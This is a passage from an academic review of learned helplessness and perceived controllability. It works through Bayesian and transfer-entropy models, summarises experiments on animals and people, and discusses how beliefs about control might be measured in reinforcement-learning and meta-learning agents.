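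In a simple version of the top level, every task is either controllable or not, and the agent's belief about the proportion of controllable tasks is a Beta distribution, Beta(*a*, *b*). The agent behaves as if it had already met *a* controllable tasks and *b* uncontrollable ones. Its probability that the next task is controllable is *p* = *a* / (*a* + *b*), and it adds one to *a* or *b* each time it discovers a new task's type.

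With a Beta(2, 2) prior, p starts at 0.5. One uncontrollable task lowers it to 2/5, or 0.4, and one controllable task raises it to 3/5, or 0.6. After one of each, p returns to 3/6, or 0.5. This roughly matches the immunised dogs, which still escaped normally after inescapable shock, and the value of 0.6 after a controllable task fits their extra effort in the harness.

But the model also reveals a difficulty that is easy to miss in the verbal theory. A dog that gets 64 shocks in a harness has plenty of evidence about the harness, but the whole session counts as only one uncontrollable task when the dog updates its belief about situations in general. A fall in that belief from 0.5 to 0.4 doesn't seem like enough to keep a dog sitting on an electrified floor. There are three possible explanations. The dog's general belief might be easy to change. With Beta(0.5, 0.5), one bad session lowers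 p from 0.5 to 0.25. The dog might also see the box and the harness as the same kind of situation because both involve shock, which is close to what Seligman and Maier thought. Or it might treat each shock, rather than each situation, as new evidence about the world.

The model in *Prospective and Pavlovian mechanisms in aversive behaviour* uses the last approach. It calculates control in the current context as the value of the best action minus the value of the worst. After every trial, in every context, it moves a general estimate of control slightly towards that value. When a simulated rat enters a new context, everything resets except the general estimate. One simulated rat had 500 trials of uncontrollable shock and another had 7,000. Both then encountered a new cue, after which pulling a chain avoided the shock 90% of the time, but only the rat with 7,000 trials became helpless.

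That reproduces the basic finding, and it fits the idea that helplessness takes long exposure. The exact numbers mean little, because they depend on the size of each nudge, and real dogs needed 64 shocks. More importantly, the model ignores how the shocks are spread across situations. For this simulated rat, 7,000 shocks in one cage are as damaging as one shock in each of 7,000 similar cages, but a good statistician would learn far more about the world from the second history. An experiment could tell the two kinds of learner apart by holding the number of bad outcomes fixed and spreading them over one task or over many, and it would be much easier to run on artificial agents than on dogs.

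### A worked example

Suppose relief from something unpleasant is worth 1 to an agent, and acting reduces its payoff by 0.2. Relief comes with probability 0.9 if the agent acts in a controllable task, and 0.3 otherwise. The agent begins with a Beta(2, 2) prior over the fraction of tasks that are controllable.

For a single trial, the comparison is short:

- Waiting is worth 0.3.
- Acting is worth 0.9p + 0.3(1 − p) − 0.2, which comes to 0.1 + 0.6p.

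Acting is better than waiting when p is above 1/3. At the start p is 0.5, so the agent acts. After six tasks that it knows were uncontrollable, p is 2/10, or 0.2. Acting is now worth 0.22, which is less than waiting is worth, so the agent waits.

The agent then learns nothing about control from waiting, because relief follows waiting three times in ten whether or not the task is controllable. Even after waiting through a thousand controllable tasks, its p would still be 0.2. Granwald, Dayan and colleagues (2025), in *A task-invariant prior explains trial-by-trial active avoidance behaviour*, build the same feature into a model of human choices. A successful attempt adds one to a, a failed attempt adds one to b, and a decision to do nothing leaves both unchanged. In this model, people therefore gather evidence about their actions only if they are optimistic enough to act.

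The trap depends on the agent learning nothing about its control from waiting. If relief followed waiting less often in controllable tasks than in uncontrollable ones, the agent could wait and use how often relief came to judge whether it had control. It could also learn this by seeing another agent succeed.

Now give the agent ten trials in the same task, and let its first attempt reveal which type of task it is. If the task turns out to be controllable, the agent acts on the other nine trials and gains 0.9 − 0.2 − 0.3 = 0.4 on each, compared with waiting. If not, it waits. The average advantage of trying once over never trying is:

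(0.6p − 0.2) + 9 × 0.4p = 4.2p − 0.2

This is positive when p is above 1/21 (about 0.048). The agent with p = 0.2, which was right to wait when it had one trial, now expects to gain 0.64 by trying. It takes 39 uncontrollable tasks to bring p below the new threshold.

With H trials, the threshold works out at 1 / (1 + 2H), and the number of uncontrollable tasks needed to stop the agent grows in step with H:

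| Trials in the task | Trying pays if p is above | Uncontrollable tasks that stop the agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.333 | 3 |
| 2 | 0.200 | 7 |
| 10 | 0.048 | 39 |
| 100 | 0.005 | 399 |

It is generous to assume that one attempt shows the agent whether it has control. In a real task the agent would see only whether relief came, and relief sometimes comes regardless of what the agent does. If the agent has to judge from that, and stops trying at the best moment, the threshold for ten trials rises to about 0.087. It then takes 19 uncontrollable tasks to make the agent give up, which is fewer than before but still many.

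### What keeps an agent passive

It is therefore harder than it first seems to explain why a reasonable agent would stay passive, because a single attempt takes little effort and the agent can keep using what it learns long afterward. Passivity lasts only if at least one of three conditions holds.

The agent may have a short horizon, either because only a trial or two remain or because it gives little weight to anything beyond the next moment. An animal in pain might well have a short horizon, though nobody has measured this for dogs in a shuttle box.

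An agent may avoid trying because it has a strong prior that it lacks control. An agent that starts from Beta(1, 30) has a prior mean of 0.032 and won't try even with ten trials ahead, although nothing has gone wrong yet in the experiment.

An agent may also give up because trying takes too much effort. If the penalty for acting in the example rises from 0.2 to 0.5, the threshold for ten trials climbs back to 1/3, so three uncontrollable tasks are again enough to make the agent stop trying. This could help explain why rats became reliably helpless only when escape was demanding. Having to press a lever three times takes more effort, and it also makes control harder to discover, because a rat that presses once and stops will see nothing happen.

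The example assumed that the agent knew six tasks had been uncontrollable. An agent facing single trials would not have found that out by itself, because it would have stopped trying after the third task, with p at 2/7, and learned nothing from the other three. Passivity that an agent reaches by its own choice is therefore easy to reverse. If someone makes it try one controllable task, p rises to 3/8 and it starts acting again. The agent reaches 0.2 only if it can't opt out of the tasks or someone tells it the results. It then needs three controllable tasks to recover.

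Random behaviour also breaks the trap. Huys and colleagues, like most modellers of human choice, assume that people usually pick the better option but sometimes don't, and that mistakes are commoner when the options are close in value:

P(act) = exp(βQ(act)) / [exp(βQ(act)) + exp(βQ(wait))]

The higher β is, the more consistently an agent chooses the option it values more. With p at 0.2 and one trial considered at a time, waiting is worth only 0.08 more than acting. An agent with β = 10 still acts on about 31% of trials and soon finds out if its belief is wrong, whereas one with β = 50 acts on under 2%. The most consistent agents are therefore the most likely to stay stuck with a mistaken belief. Training can produce a similar mixture of belief and habit in simulated agents, and in some of them memory comes to function like a belief about the task.

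Passivity can also sustain itself without any belief about control. In *Prospective and Pavlovian mechanisms in aversive behaviour*, a planning system competes with an inborn freezing response, which grows stronger as the simulated rat expects more shock. In one simulation, pulling a chain avoided the shock only 20% of the time. The rat froze, freezing led to shock, and the shock made the cue more frightening, which caused more freezing. The rat got stuck in this cycle even though it had some control over the shock and had partly learned how to use it.

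### Thinking less instead of trying less

An agent that doubts its control might keep acting but stop choosing carefully. In *Controllability and Resource-Rational Planning*, Lieder, Goodman and Huys (2013) start from the fact that planning takes time and effort. Planning helps only to the extent that the best option is better than the others, and in an uncontrollable environment that difference is small. An agent therefore has less reason to put mental effort into a decision when it thinks it has less control.

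An agent chooses between two buttons, neither of which takes effort to press. In a controllable task, one button brings relief with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.3. In an uncontrollable task, both bring relief with probability 0.3. The agent can work out which button is better by thinking, which subtracts 0.1 from its reward, where relief counts as 1. Picking at random in a controllable task succeeds 60% of the time, so thinking raises the chance of relief by 0.3 in that task and doesn't change it in an uncontrollable one. If p is the agent's prior probability that the task is controllable, thinking is worthwhile only when 0.3p > 0.1, or p > 1/3. An agent with p = 0.2 will press a button without thinking, and an observer will see it as careless or slow to learn.

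Lieder and colleagues report that their model reproduces a pattern seen in depression: patients were less likely to repeat a choice that had been rewarded or avoid one that had led to a loss. The model also predicts that, if thinking less means deciding faster, a helpless person should make hard choices quickly. Thinking less could also explain why students who did badly on anagrams after unsolvable puzzles insisted that they had tried as hard as anyone. They may have kept up their effort in general while searching less thoroughly for each word. Nobody measured how thoroughly they searched, though, and their reports fit other explanations equally well.

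An agent that stops planning falls back on its default behavior. *Controllability governs the balance between Pavlovian and instrumental action selection* found that people with little control over rewards relied more on an automatic tendency to respond. In the paper's Bayesian model, this happens because the agent prefers the simpler prediction, which ignores actions. By contrast, a frightened rat freezes by default, so it looks like it is giving up when it stops planning.

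### Low control or low reward

Behavior that suggests a belief in low control can also come from an expectation that nothing good will come of acting, and the two are easy to confuse both in the equations and in life. In the choice rule above, β multiplies the values of the options, so caring half as much about points has the same effect as halving β. In both cases, the difference between good and bad machines has less influence on choice. A belief in low control also shrinks the differences between machines. When Huys and colleagues simulated people and tried to recover the two quantities from their choices, the estimates were correlated.

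To address this, they added a second task, in which participants chose 300 times between two stacks of cards whose chances of winning drifted. The model for this task has no parameter for control, so they could estimate sensitivity to reward from it and use that estimate in the casino task. Lower sensitivity was then associated with anhedonia, the loss of pleasure in things one used to enjoy, and a low-control prior was associated with hopelessness. A simple dividing line based on both measures correctly sorted 83% of participants into patients and healthy volunteers. That figure is fragile because the study had 32 participants, some of them unpaid, and the groups were not matched for age. The method of measuring the response to reward in a task where beliefs about control play no role, then using it to interpret a task where they do, is more useful than the accuracy figure.

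Raising the stakes does little to distinguish a belief that control is unlikely from indifference to reward, because higher stakes can overcome both. If relief is worth V instead of 1, acting in a single trial is worthwhile when p is above 1 / (3V), so an agent with p = 0.2 should start trying again once V exceeds about 1.7. Only an agent nearly certain that it lacks control would still not act. Stronger shocks did not make helpless dogs jump. Either the dogs were almost sure that jumping was useless, which one session in a harness hardly justifies, or something other than a calculation kept them still. Greater fear, and the increased freezing that comes with it, would be enough to keep them still.

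A better test uses the price of an agent's time. Boureau, Sokol-Hessner and Daw, in *Deciding How To Decide*, offer a rough formula for when careful thought is worth it:

Net benefit of careful control ≈ controllability − average reward

Average reward enters the formula with a minus sign because time spent deliberating could be spent on other rewarding things. An agent in a poor environment gives up less by deliberating, so scarce reward should make it deliberate more, while lack of control should make it deliberate less. Boureau and colleagues call the formula a cartoon, and it leaves out a lot, but an experiment could test these predictions by varying reward and control separately and measuring how long subjects think.

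The Bayesian account may also help explain why rare rewards slow recovery. In the key-pressing game from *Learned Helplessness and Learned Prevalence*, yoked players recovered at once if every new key gave a reward, but stayed cautious if only one in five did. An agent with a pessimistic prior about control should do the same. If every attempt succeeds, the first one shows that things have changed, but if four in five fail even with full control, a few failures look like a continued lack of control. Frequent reward might therefore matter because it makes trying informative. However, by the researchers' indirect measure, yoked players had doubted their control only in the condition where they recovered at once, which fits this explanation poorly.

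Granwald and colleagues found more direct support for a general prior. They gave 279 people two tasks with different stories, one about fighting off robbers to keep some tips and the other about repairing machines to limit a loss. In both, doing nothing guaranteed the bad outcome, so the amount of control people had was equal to the chance that acting would work. A model with one prior for both tasks fitted people's choices better than a model with a separate prior for each. People seem to have brought this prior to the experiment, which didn't try to create it, so the result doesn't show whether uncontrollable outcomes produce such a prior.

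### Where the animals depart from the model

The Beta belief depends on how many tasks of each type the agent has met but not on their order, so a controllable task should help as much after an uncontrollable one as before it. The evidence from dogs is hard to reconcile with this. Ten escape trials before the uncontrollable task protected dogs from helplessness, but experimenters had to drag three dogs that were already helpless across the box between 20 and 50 times before they crossed by themselves.

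If each pull counted as the dog's own action, the pulls should have overwhelmed any sensible prior. With the probabilities of the worked example, the odds that the task is controllable triple each time relief follows an action, so 20 such successes multiply them by about 3.5 billion. But the dog didn't act; somebody pulled it on a leash, and the shock stopped. Hew and Bramley note that crediting oneself with an outcome takes a judgement about what would have happened otherwise and some idea of how things work. A dog might reasonably conclude that being dragged ends shocks. The model can't represent that conclusion because it assumes the agent knows which events were its own doing.

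The Bayesian model better explains the dogs that jumped once, ended the shock, and then went back to sitting through it, because a sufficiently pessimistic agent can reasonably attribute a success to luck. Suppose an agent that puts the probability of having control at p = 0.05 happens to act, and relief follows. The relief might have come anyway, so p rises only to 0.14, and if only a single trial is at stake, the agent is still right to wait. If p had started at 0.2, the same success would have raised it to 0.43, and the agent would have kept acting.

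These models also have trouble explaining the effect of time. Dogs that spent 48 hours away from the apparatus after their shocks escaped normally, but in the models a belief changes only with evidence, and the dogs received none during those two days. Adding the assumption that the world changes, so that old evidence counts for less, would let the belief drift back to where it started. But helpless dogs that had already failed to escape in the box were still failing a week later, which drift alone would not predict. The temporary changes in the brainstem that Baratta and colleagues describe explain the recovery more simply.

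### When giving up is right

An agent that waits after 39 uncontrollable tasks may be making the right choice. In the ten-trial example, the agent loses 0.2 by trying in an uncontrollable task and 4 by not trying in a controllable one. The second loss is 20 times the first, so trying is worthwhile unless the odds against control are longer than 20 to 1, as they are after 39 uncontrollable tasks.

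Helplessness experiments are designed to restore control in the test without warning, so an agent that expects its earlier lack of control to continue will be wrong. Failing the test harms the agent but doesn't prove that it reasoned badly, since it generalised from the only sample it had. Its reasoning is at fault if it treats evidence from one situation as though it came from dozens, or if it misses a clear sign that things have changed.

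Findings on depression complicate the view that helplessness is a distortion. Chase (2021), in *Computing the Uncontrollable*, points out that the animal findings have not always applied cleanly to people, and that in some experiments depressed people judged the link between actions and outcomes more accurately than others did. Healthy people may therefore be the biased ones. Their bias could still help them, because someone who overrates their control keeps testing it, at a small loss each time, whereas someone who underrates it may never learn that they have more.

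To tell whether an agent's helplessness is an error or a good inference, an experimenter would have to draw the exposure and test tasks from one pool, with a known share of controllable tasks, and see when the agent stops trying. Suppose the payoffs are the same as in the worked example, one task in ten is controllable, and the agent has had long enough to learn this. If each task lasts one trial, the agent should wait. If each lasts ten, it should try at least once per task, and an agent that only waits forgoes an average of 0.22 per task.

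## How people estimate control trial by trial

The agent in the worked example learned from one attempt whether it had control. People usually have to work this out from a series of events, some of which would have happened whatever they did, and how much control they have can change without warning. Two computational accounts describe how they might keep a running estimate. In both, the learner predicts what comes next once using its own actions and once ignoring them, then infers control from how much the actions improve the prediction.

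### Drivers and passengers

A driver who wants to predict where the car will go has to consider her own hands. A nervous passenger should ignore his own hands and watch the driver's. Ligneul, Mainen and colleagues (2022), in *Stress-sensitive inference of task controllability*, use this example to introduce two models of the world: an "actor" model, which includes one's own actions, and a "spectator" model, which leaves them out. The benefit of including actions is a quantity called transfer entropy:

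TE = H(S′ | S) − H(S′ | S, A)

The first term is how uncertain the next state S′ is to someone who knows only the current state S. The second is the uncertainty that remains once they also know the action A. If knowing the action does not reduce the uncertainty, TE is zero and there is no control.

This avoids the confusion between control and predictability that troubled the low-entropy definition. Suppose there are three states, with two actions available in each, and a hidden rule that holds 90% of the time. The other two states share the remaining 10%. For someone who picks both actions equally often, the uncertainties in bits are:

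| What decides the next state | Knowing the state | Knowing the state and action | TE |
|---|---|---|---|
| The current state | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0 |
| The action | 1.24 | 0.57 | 0.67 |

Actions have equally predictable results under both rules, but only the second rule gives any control.

Transfer entropy also handles a case where a simple ΔP can be misleading. Rain is much more likely after a forecaster announces it, so ΔP is high, but forecasters don't control the weather. Their announcements and the rain both depend on earlier weather, so the announcement doesn't help someone who already knows the state of the atmosphere predict rain.

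Ligneul and colleagues propose that people track an approximation of this quantity. After each step, both models raise the probability of the state that occurred and lower the others, at a learning rate α:

- For the state that occurred: p ← p + α(1 − p)
- For the other states: p ← p(1 − α)

The actor model keeps separate probabilities for every combination of state and action, and the spectator model keeps them only for every state. A running score, Ω, follows the gap between the probabilities that the two models gave to what happened:

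Ω ← Ω + α_Ω[p(s′ | s, a) − p(s′ | s) − Ω]

A second formula turns the score into an estimate of control between 0 and 1:

ω = 1 / (1 + exp[−β(Ω − threshold)])

The learner's prediction gives weight ω to the actor model and 1 − ω to the spectator model. The threshold sets how much evidence the learner needs before inferring control, and β sets how sharply the estimate of control changes near that threshold.

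In the example above, when actions determine the next state, the actor model gives the most likely state a probability of 0.9 and the spectator model gives it 0.475. Ω settles at about 0.36. With β at 10, ω is 0.83 if the threshold is 0.2 but 0.29 if it is 0.45, so two people with different thresholds can reach opposite conclusions from the same evidence.

### Asking about the road not taken

Ligneul and colleagues had people explore a world of three shapes by choosing between colours. Sometimes the chosen colour determined the next shape and sometimes the current shape did, and the rule changed without notice. After every six or seven choices, participants predicted which shape would follow each of the two colours available at a given shape. Different predictions for the two colours implied that they thought their choice mattered. Exploration involved no rewards or losses, so the researchers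 couldn't mistake a dislike of low reward for a belief in low control.

Fifty people played the basic version, 32 played in a brain scanner, and 54 played after receiving electric shocks. In all three experiments, the model that compares actor and spectator predictions explained people's answers better than an actor model alone. In the first experiment, it correctly predicted whether players would treat the world as controllable 72.1% of the time, compared with 66.5% for the actor model. It also beat two models that infer control only from the actor's probabilities, one from how certain they are and the other from how much they differ between actions.

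The advantage over the actor model is modest, and in theory it should depend on how often the rules change. If the rules never changed, an actor model would eventually learn that both colours lead to the same place. A separate estimate of control helps when the rules change often, because the learner can switch models instead of relearning every transition.

Players also took longer to choose when their estimated control was high, and those who slowed down most tended to predict best. This fits Lieder and colleagues' proposal that careful thought is less worthwhile without control, though here players slowed down even with no reward at stake.

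These estimates only work if people explore. Under one of the rules, players could stay on a favourite shape indefinitely by repeating a colour. The next state would then be fully predictable whether or not the action was known, so transfer entropy would be zero even though the player had full control. An agent that always gets what it wants in the same way can therefore produce the same statistics as one that has no influence.

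People get better at choosing informative tests as they grow up. In *Developmental shifts in computations used to detect environmental controllability*, Raab, Foord and colleagues (2022) adapted the game for 90 people aged 8 to 25. The colour of the chosen plane determined where one pilot flew, while the other pilot followed a fixed route. At each island, only one of the two planes could reveal which pilot was flying, because the other would go to the same place with either pilot. Children could tell the pilots apart, but accuracy improved with age. Younger players relied on evidence from random choices, while older players more often picked the informative plane.

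People sometimes make mistakes on purpose to find out whether their performance affects the feedback they get. *Active disambiguation guides inferring controllability and cause in social interactions* describes an inference in which control is proportional to the drop in feedback after a deliberate mistake, divided by how well the person normally performs. If failing on purpose hardly changes the feedback, the person probably has little control.

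### After inescapable shocks

Of the 54 people in the shock experiment, 27 could learn which of six keys prevented a mild shock after each cue. The other 27 were yoked to them and got the same shocks whatever they pressed. Everyone then played the game with shapes, which involved no shocks.

Ligneul and colleagues estimated that the yoked group's threshold for inferring control was between 0.12 and 0.39 higher than that of the group with control, a large effect (1.1 standard deviations). The yoked group therefore had a lower average ω, a fairly large effect (0.77 standard deviations). In the yoked group, but not in the group with control, people who had been more anxious beforehand had lower estimates of control.

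The shapes shared no cues, actions or outcomes with the shocks, so this is stronger evidence of transfer than the dog experiments provided. The model also separates people's estimate of control from how they act on it, so the estimate is closer to an efficacy belief than a failure to escape is. But the yoked group predicted the next shape about as accurately as the others (61% against 65%, not significantly different), so they weren't helpless in the sense of failing at the later task.

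The equations suggest how an estimate of control can fall without much loss of accuracy. At ω = 0.29 in the example, the mixture still gives the right state a probability of 0.60 and the next most probable state 0.35. The spectator model rates those two states equally, so even a small contribution from the actor model makes the right one more probable. The most direct behavioural sign of the change was also weak, as yoked players gave the same answer for both colours more often, but the difference was only just significant in a one-tailed test.

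The study also had no unexposed group, so uncontrollable shocks may have raised the threshold, as the 1976 theory would predict, or having control may have lowered it, as the 2016 theory would predict.

### Falling back on reflexes

In an experiment by Wayne Hershberger, newborn chicks kept chasing a cup of food that retreated as they approached. They couldn't easily learn to get the food by walking away from it. In *Controllability governs the balance between Pavlovian and instrumental action selection*, Dorfman and Gershman ask when such reflexes should override learned actions.

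The model has two predictors of reward. The Pavlovian predictor learns how often reward follows each cue, whatever the learner does. The instrumental predictor learns this separately for each action. It can represent anything the Pavlovian predictor can, but it divides its data among the actions. After ten trials with a cue, the Pavlovian predictor has ten observations, while the instrumental predictor might have five for each action. If actions make no difference to reward, splitting the data only makes the estimates noisier.

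After each outcome, the model updates L, the logarithm of the odds that the environment is uncontrollable:

L ← L + log[P(outcome | cue) / P(outcome | cue, action)]

It then converts L into w, the probability that the environment is uncontrollable:

w = 1 / (1 + e^(−L))

The value of each response is a mixture of what the two predictors recommend. The Pavlovian predictor favours approaching anything that promises reward, so it gives "press" the cue's average reward and "hold back" nothing:

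- Value of pressing = w × θ(cue) + (1 − w) × θ(cue, press)
- Value of holding back = (1 − w) × θ(cue, hold back)

Here θ is the estimated chance of reward. Take a cue for which holding back pays 75% of the time, pressing pays 25%, and the average is 50%:

| Belief that there is no control (w) | Value of pressing | Value of holding back |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
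| 0.8 | 0.45 | 0.15 |

When w is above one half, the learner favours the wrong response, although its instrumental predictor has the right answer.

Dorfman and Gershman tested this with a Go/No-Go game, in which players either press a key or hold back. Pressing for one coloured square earned a reward 75% of the time, as did holding back for another. A third square was a decoy. In the low-control condition, either response to the decoy earned a reward 50% of the time. In the high-control condition, pressing for it earned a reward 80% of the time. Each square appeared 40 times. After exclusions, 185 people played in only one condition and 129 played in both.

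Both experiments measured Go bias, which is accuracy on the square that required pressing minus accuracy on the square that required holding back. It was larger in the low-control condition, by 0.31 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.18 in the second. Both differences are small and only just statistically significant. The model also fitted better when w changed with experience than when each person had a fixed w.

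The two squares used to measure the bias worked identically in both conditions. Only the decoy differed, so people's lack of control over it seems to have affected how they responded to squares they could control, which makes the bias relevant to helplessness. In the model, the decoy affects responses to the other squares because all three share one w.

The high-control decoy also gave rewards more often, so control and reward varied together. Dorfman and Gershman reply that extra reward for pressing should have strengthened the Go bias in that condition, the opposite of what they found. Another concern is that the study excluded about three in ten participants, including anyone who scored below 30% on one type of trial. That cutoff would exclude people who nearly always pressed.

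Low control made people act more in this game because the reflex when offered a reward is to approach. When a loss is threatened, low control should make people act less, like the frightened rat that freezes when it stops planning. Csifcsák, Melsæter and Mittner, in *Intermittent absence of control during reinforcement learning interferes with Pavlovian bias*, used a version with both rewards and losses. In three of nine rounds, 23 yoked players received feedback recorded from players with control. They relied more on reflexes than the 23 players with control, but did no worse in the rounds where they had control themselves. Afterwards, the yoked players rated their control at 62 out of 100 on average and the others at 58, so their ratings did not reflect the change in their behaviour.

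### One prior for robbers and broken machines

Neither account shows that people bring the same estimate of control to different problems. Granwald and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that they do, using games in which players fought robbers and repaired machines. Each robber or machine had its own hidden chance of success, from about 8% to 92%, and players faced it for four to eight trials in a row.

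The games differ in whether players stand to gain or lose, but the underlying choice is the same. If μ is the believed chance of success, then for a tip of 100 points and a fight that costs 35:

- Fighting is worth 100μ − 35, and handing over the money is worth 0.
- For a machine worth 100 points and a repair that costs 35, repairing is worth −35 − 100(1 − μ), and letting it break is worth −100.

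In both cases, acting is better when μ is above 0.35. This threshold varies with the offer and the cost, so a player's choices show where μ starts and how quickly it changes.

When Granwald and colleagues fitted the two games separately, the average of a person's prior in one game correlated with its average in the other, at 0.36 in the first block of trials and 0.56 in the second. The single-prior model best described an estimated 58% of people in the first block and 69% in the second. The prior was also fairly stable. Among 101 people who came back about 16 days later, its average had a test-retest reliability of about 0.75, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

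It is less certain what this shared belief is. Granwald and colleagues acknowledge that their data can't distinguish a shared prior from a shared starting guess and learning rate. Acting was also always a gamble, while doing nothing was always safe, and the model has no separate term for risk preference, so someone who likes gambling would look optimistic about their actions in both games. People also acted more often against robbers than on machines (66% of trials versus about 60%), and the joint model needed an extra bias term for the machines.

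Every player faced the same range of success rates, so the games can't show whether losing control changes the prior. A model that returns to the same prior for each new robber fit people's choices better than one that carries everything over from the last robber, but this result rules out only complete carry-over. A hierarchical prior that shifts slightly with each new robber would fall between these two models, and Granwald and colleagues leave that possibility open.

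The shock experiment includes the exposure to uncontrollable outcomes that the other design lacks, but it has only one later task. Combining the two designs would mean measuring people's priors in the robber task, giving half of them yoked outcomes, and measuring their priors again in the machine task. The threshold that rose after uncontrollable shocks may reflect the same belief as these priors. Granwald and colleagues expect the two to be related, but they did not measure both.

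A single probability may also be too simple to represent control. Solomyak, Emanuel and Eldar (2026) argue in *The resource elasticity of control* that control often depends on how much effort, time or money a person invests, and that people have to infer this dependence too. Someone who makes a half-hearted attempt and fails may wrongly conclude that a serious attempt would also fail.

### Reading an estimate of control from an artificial agent

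Paired predictions are the easiest of these measures to apply to artificial agents. An experimenter can ask a language model what would follow each of two actions in the same situation, or query an agent's learned model of its environment. If the agent predicts the same outcome for both actions when their effects actually differ, it is underestimating its control. An experimenter could also estimate a prior like the one in the robber game from an agent's choices, but would need to vary the stakes and costs and include gambles that don't depend on acting. The Go bias is harder to measure in artificial agents because the experimenter has to know the agent's default response.

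Some agents already contain something close to an actor and a spectator. *Flexible Empowerment at Reasoning with Extended Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) trains one network to predict the next state from the current state and action, and another to predict it without the action. The networks are meant to encourage exploration, but an experimenter could compare their predictions at every step to compute Ω directly. This would show how much the agent's actions affect the next state according to its models, but not whether its policy uses that information.

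Records of behaviour alone are weaker evidence of belief. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) estimates from text how strongly an agent's actions influence later states. Over a single step, this quantity is the same as transfer entropy. The estimate measures influence under the agent's current policy, so a low value could mean that the environment is uncontrollable, that the agent has given up, or that it always does the same thing in the same situation.

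The human studies offer two methods for examining internal activity. Ligneul and colleagues trained a classifier on brain scans from six exploratory choices to predict whether the player would next answer as though the choice of colour mattered. The prediction worked in several brain regions. *Neural signatures of arbitration between Pavlovian and instrumental action selection* (Gershman, Guitart-Masip and Cavanagh, 2021) estimated w from people's choices and looked for brain signals that changed with it. A rhythm over the front of the brain weakened as w rose, while activity in part of the prefrontal cortex increased. The increase surprised the researchers, because most earlier work had linked activity there to having more control.

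Both methods would work on a neural network, where every unit can be measured. But a signal that tracks inferred control in one task may instead reflect something that changes with control, such as difficulty or the need to suppress a habit. The signal would be better evidence of an efficacy belief if it also tracked control in a second task with different actions, and if changing it altered how readily the agent tried.

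## Passivity in simulated reinforcement-learning agents

Simulated agents are a convenient place to look for such a signal, because an experimenter can copy an agent exactly, give the copies different histories and read every number inside them. Several researchers have tried to simulate learned helplessness, but the agents that became passive in these simulations faced heavy penalties and still had control. The best evidence that an agent can represent its own control comes instead from work on how agents adapt when their actions misfire.

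### Which agents could carry a belief about control

The simplest reinforcement-learning agents keep a table with one number for each action in each state. The number estimates the total reward that will follow if the agent takes that action there and chooses well afterwards. After each step, the agent adjusts one entry:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, ·) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward, s′ is the next state, α is the learning rate, and γ sets how much later rewards count. Each update changes only the entry for the state and action just experienced. Suppose an agent using this rule receives thousands of inescapable shocks in one cage and then enters a box it has never seen. The entries for the box still have their starting values, so the agent behaves there as it would with no history.

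An agent could still look helpless for a trivial reason. Designers usually have an agent act at random often early in training and less often later. If that schedule continues from exposure into the test, an exposed agent will explore less than a fresh one because it has trained for longer. Comparing it with a copy that had control would reveal the mistake, since both would have trained for the same amount of time.

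A neural network computes its values from shared parameters, so what it learns in one state can change its choices in another. In the uncontrollable tasks of the earlier worked example, acting was worth 0.1 and waiting 0.3. A very simple network that used the same number for an action in every state would learn those two values. It would then wait in any new state, even one where acting is worth 0.7.

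That would be transfer, but not of a belief about control. Suppose acting had raised the chance of relief from 0.3 to 0.5, at a penalty of 0.4. The agent would have had some control, but acting would again have been worth 0.1, and the network would have learned the same two values. The network learns the value of acting without learning whether acting changes the chance of relief.

The usual mathematical description of a task also doesn't distinguish what an agent can influence from what it can't. *Learning in Markov Decision Processes with Exogenous Dynamics* (2026) points out that this makes it hard for the agent to separate the effects of its own actions from noise, and proposes a description that makes the distinction.

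### Memory as a belief about the task

An agent with memory can do more because its activity carries information from one step to the next. In *Learning to Reinforcement Learn*, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016) trained a recurrent network on pairs of slot machines. Each episode lasted 100 pulls and used a new pair with hidden reward probabilities. The network received its last action, the resulting reward and the trial number, and the researchers cleared its memory between episodes.

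After 20,000 episodes, the researchers froze the network's weights. The network still identified the better machine in each new pair, and it lost less reward than two standard algorithms, though more than the optimal method. Without the reward as an input, it did no better than chance. These results are averages over the best five of 100 training configurations, so they don't represent typical performance. This kind of training is called meta-reinforcement learning because the agent learns how to learn.

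Humplik, Galashov and colleagues (2019), in *Meta Reinforcement Learning As Task Inference*, describe what an ideal agent of this kind would compute. It doesn't know which task w it is in, so it keeps a posterior over the possibilities. If all tasks start the same way, this is:

P(w | history) ∝ P(w) × ∏ P(reward, next state | state, action, w)

The agent starts with how common each task was in training, P(w), and multiplies this by how well the task predicts each step the agent has seen. Tasks can differ in how much the agent's actions matter. The survey *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of an agent estimating how slippery a track is. Such an estimate is close to a belief about control.

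In the worked example, each failed attempt divides the odds that the agent has control by seven. If the agent starts at even odds, its probability of having control falls to 1/8 after one failed attempt and 1/50 after two. An agent that kept such a belief in its memory could give up within a few steps, with no change to its weights.

Alver and Precup (2021), in *What Is Going On Inside Recurrent Meta Reinforcement Learning Agents?*, provide evidence on whether trained networks keep such a belief. They compared an ordinary memory agent with one whose memory they wiped after every attempt. From the second attempt on, they told the wiped agent which task it was in. In one game, one of two machines always gave a reward and the other never did. Both agents guessed on the first pull and then chose correctly, averaging 9.5 rewards in ten pulls. The two agents also performed equally well in a corridor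 with a goal at one end or the other. So in these games, the memory needs to carry only the identity of the task. The results don't show that it carries this and nothing else, and each game had only two tasks.

The comparison helps explain why, in an example from Alver and Precup, an agent trained to move a simulated ant robot forwards could not move it backwards. An agent can recognise only the kinds of task it trained on. If all of those were controllable, its memory has no state that represents a lack of control, and it will presumably mistake an uncontrollable task for a difficult or unusual controllable one.

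Later evidence is mixed on how closely an agent's memory resembles a proper belief. *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks* found that the internal dynamics of one such agent resembled those of a Bayesian learner that tracks a single quantity. But *Bayesian Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Laplace Variational Recurrent Networks* (2025) found that estimates drawn from the memory of these agents tend to be overconfident. If an agent's estimate of its control were also overconfident, the agent would give up after too few failures.

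Kuo, Dabney and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation*, tested more strictly whether an agent's memory matches the ideal Bayesian belief. They trained one network to translate the memory into the belief and another to translate the belief back into memory, then checked whether the translated states led to the same choices. Agents trained on reward alone could behave almost optimally even when their memory matched the ideal belief poorly. The match was better in agents that also learned to predict their next observation and reward.

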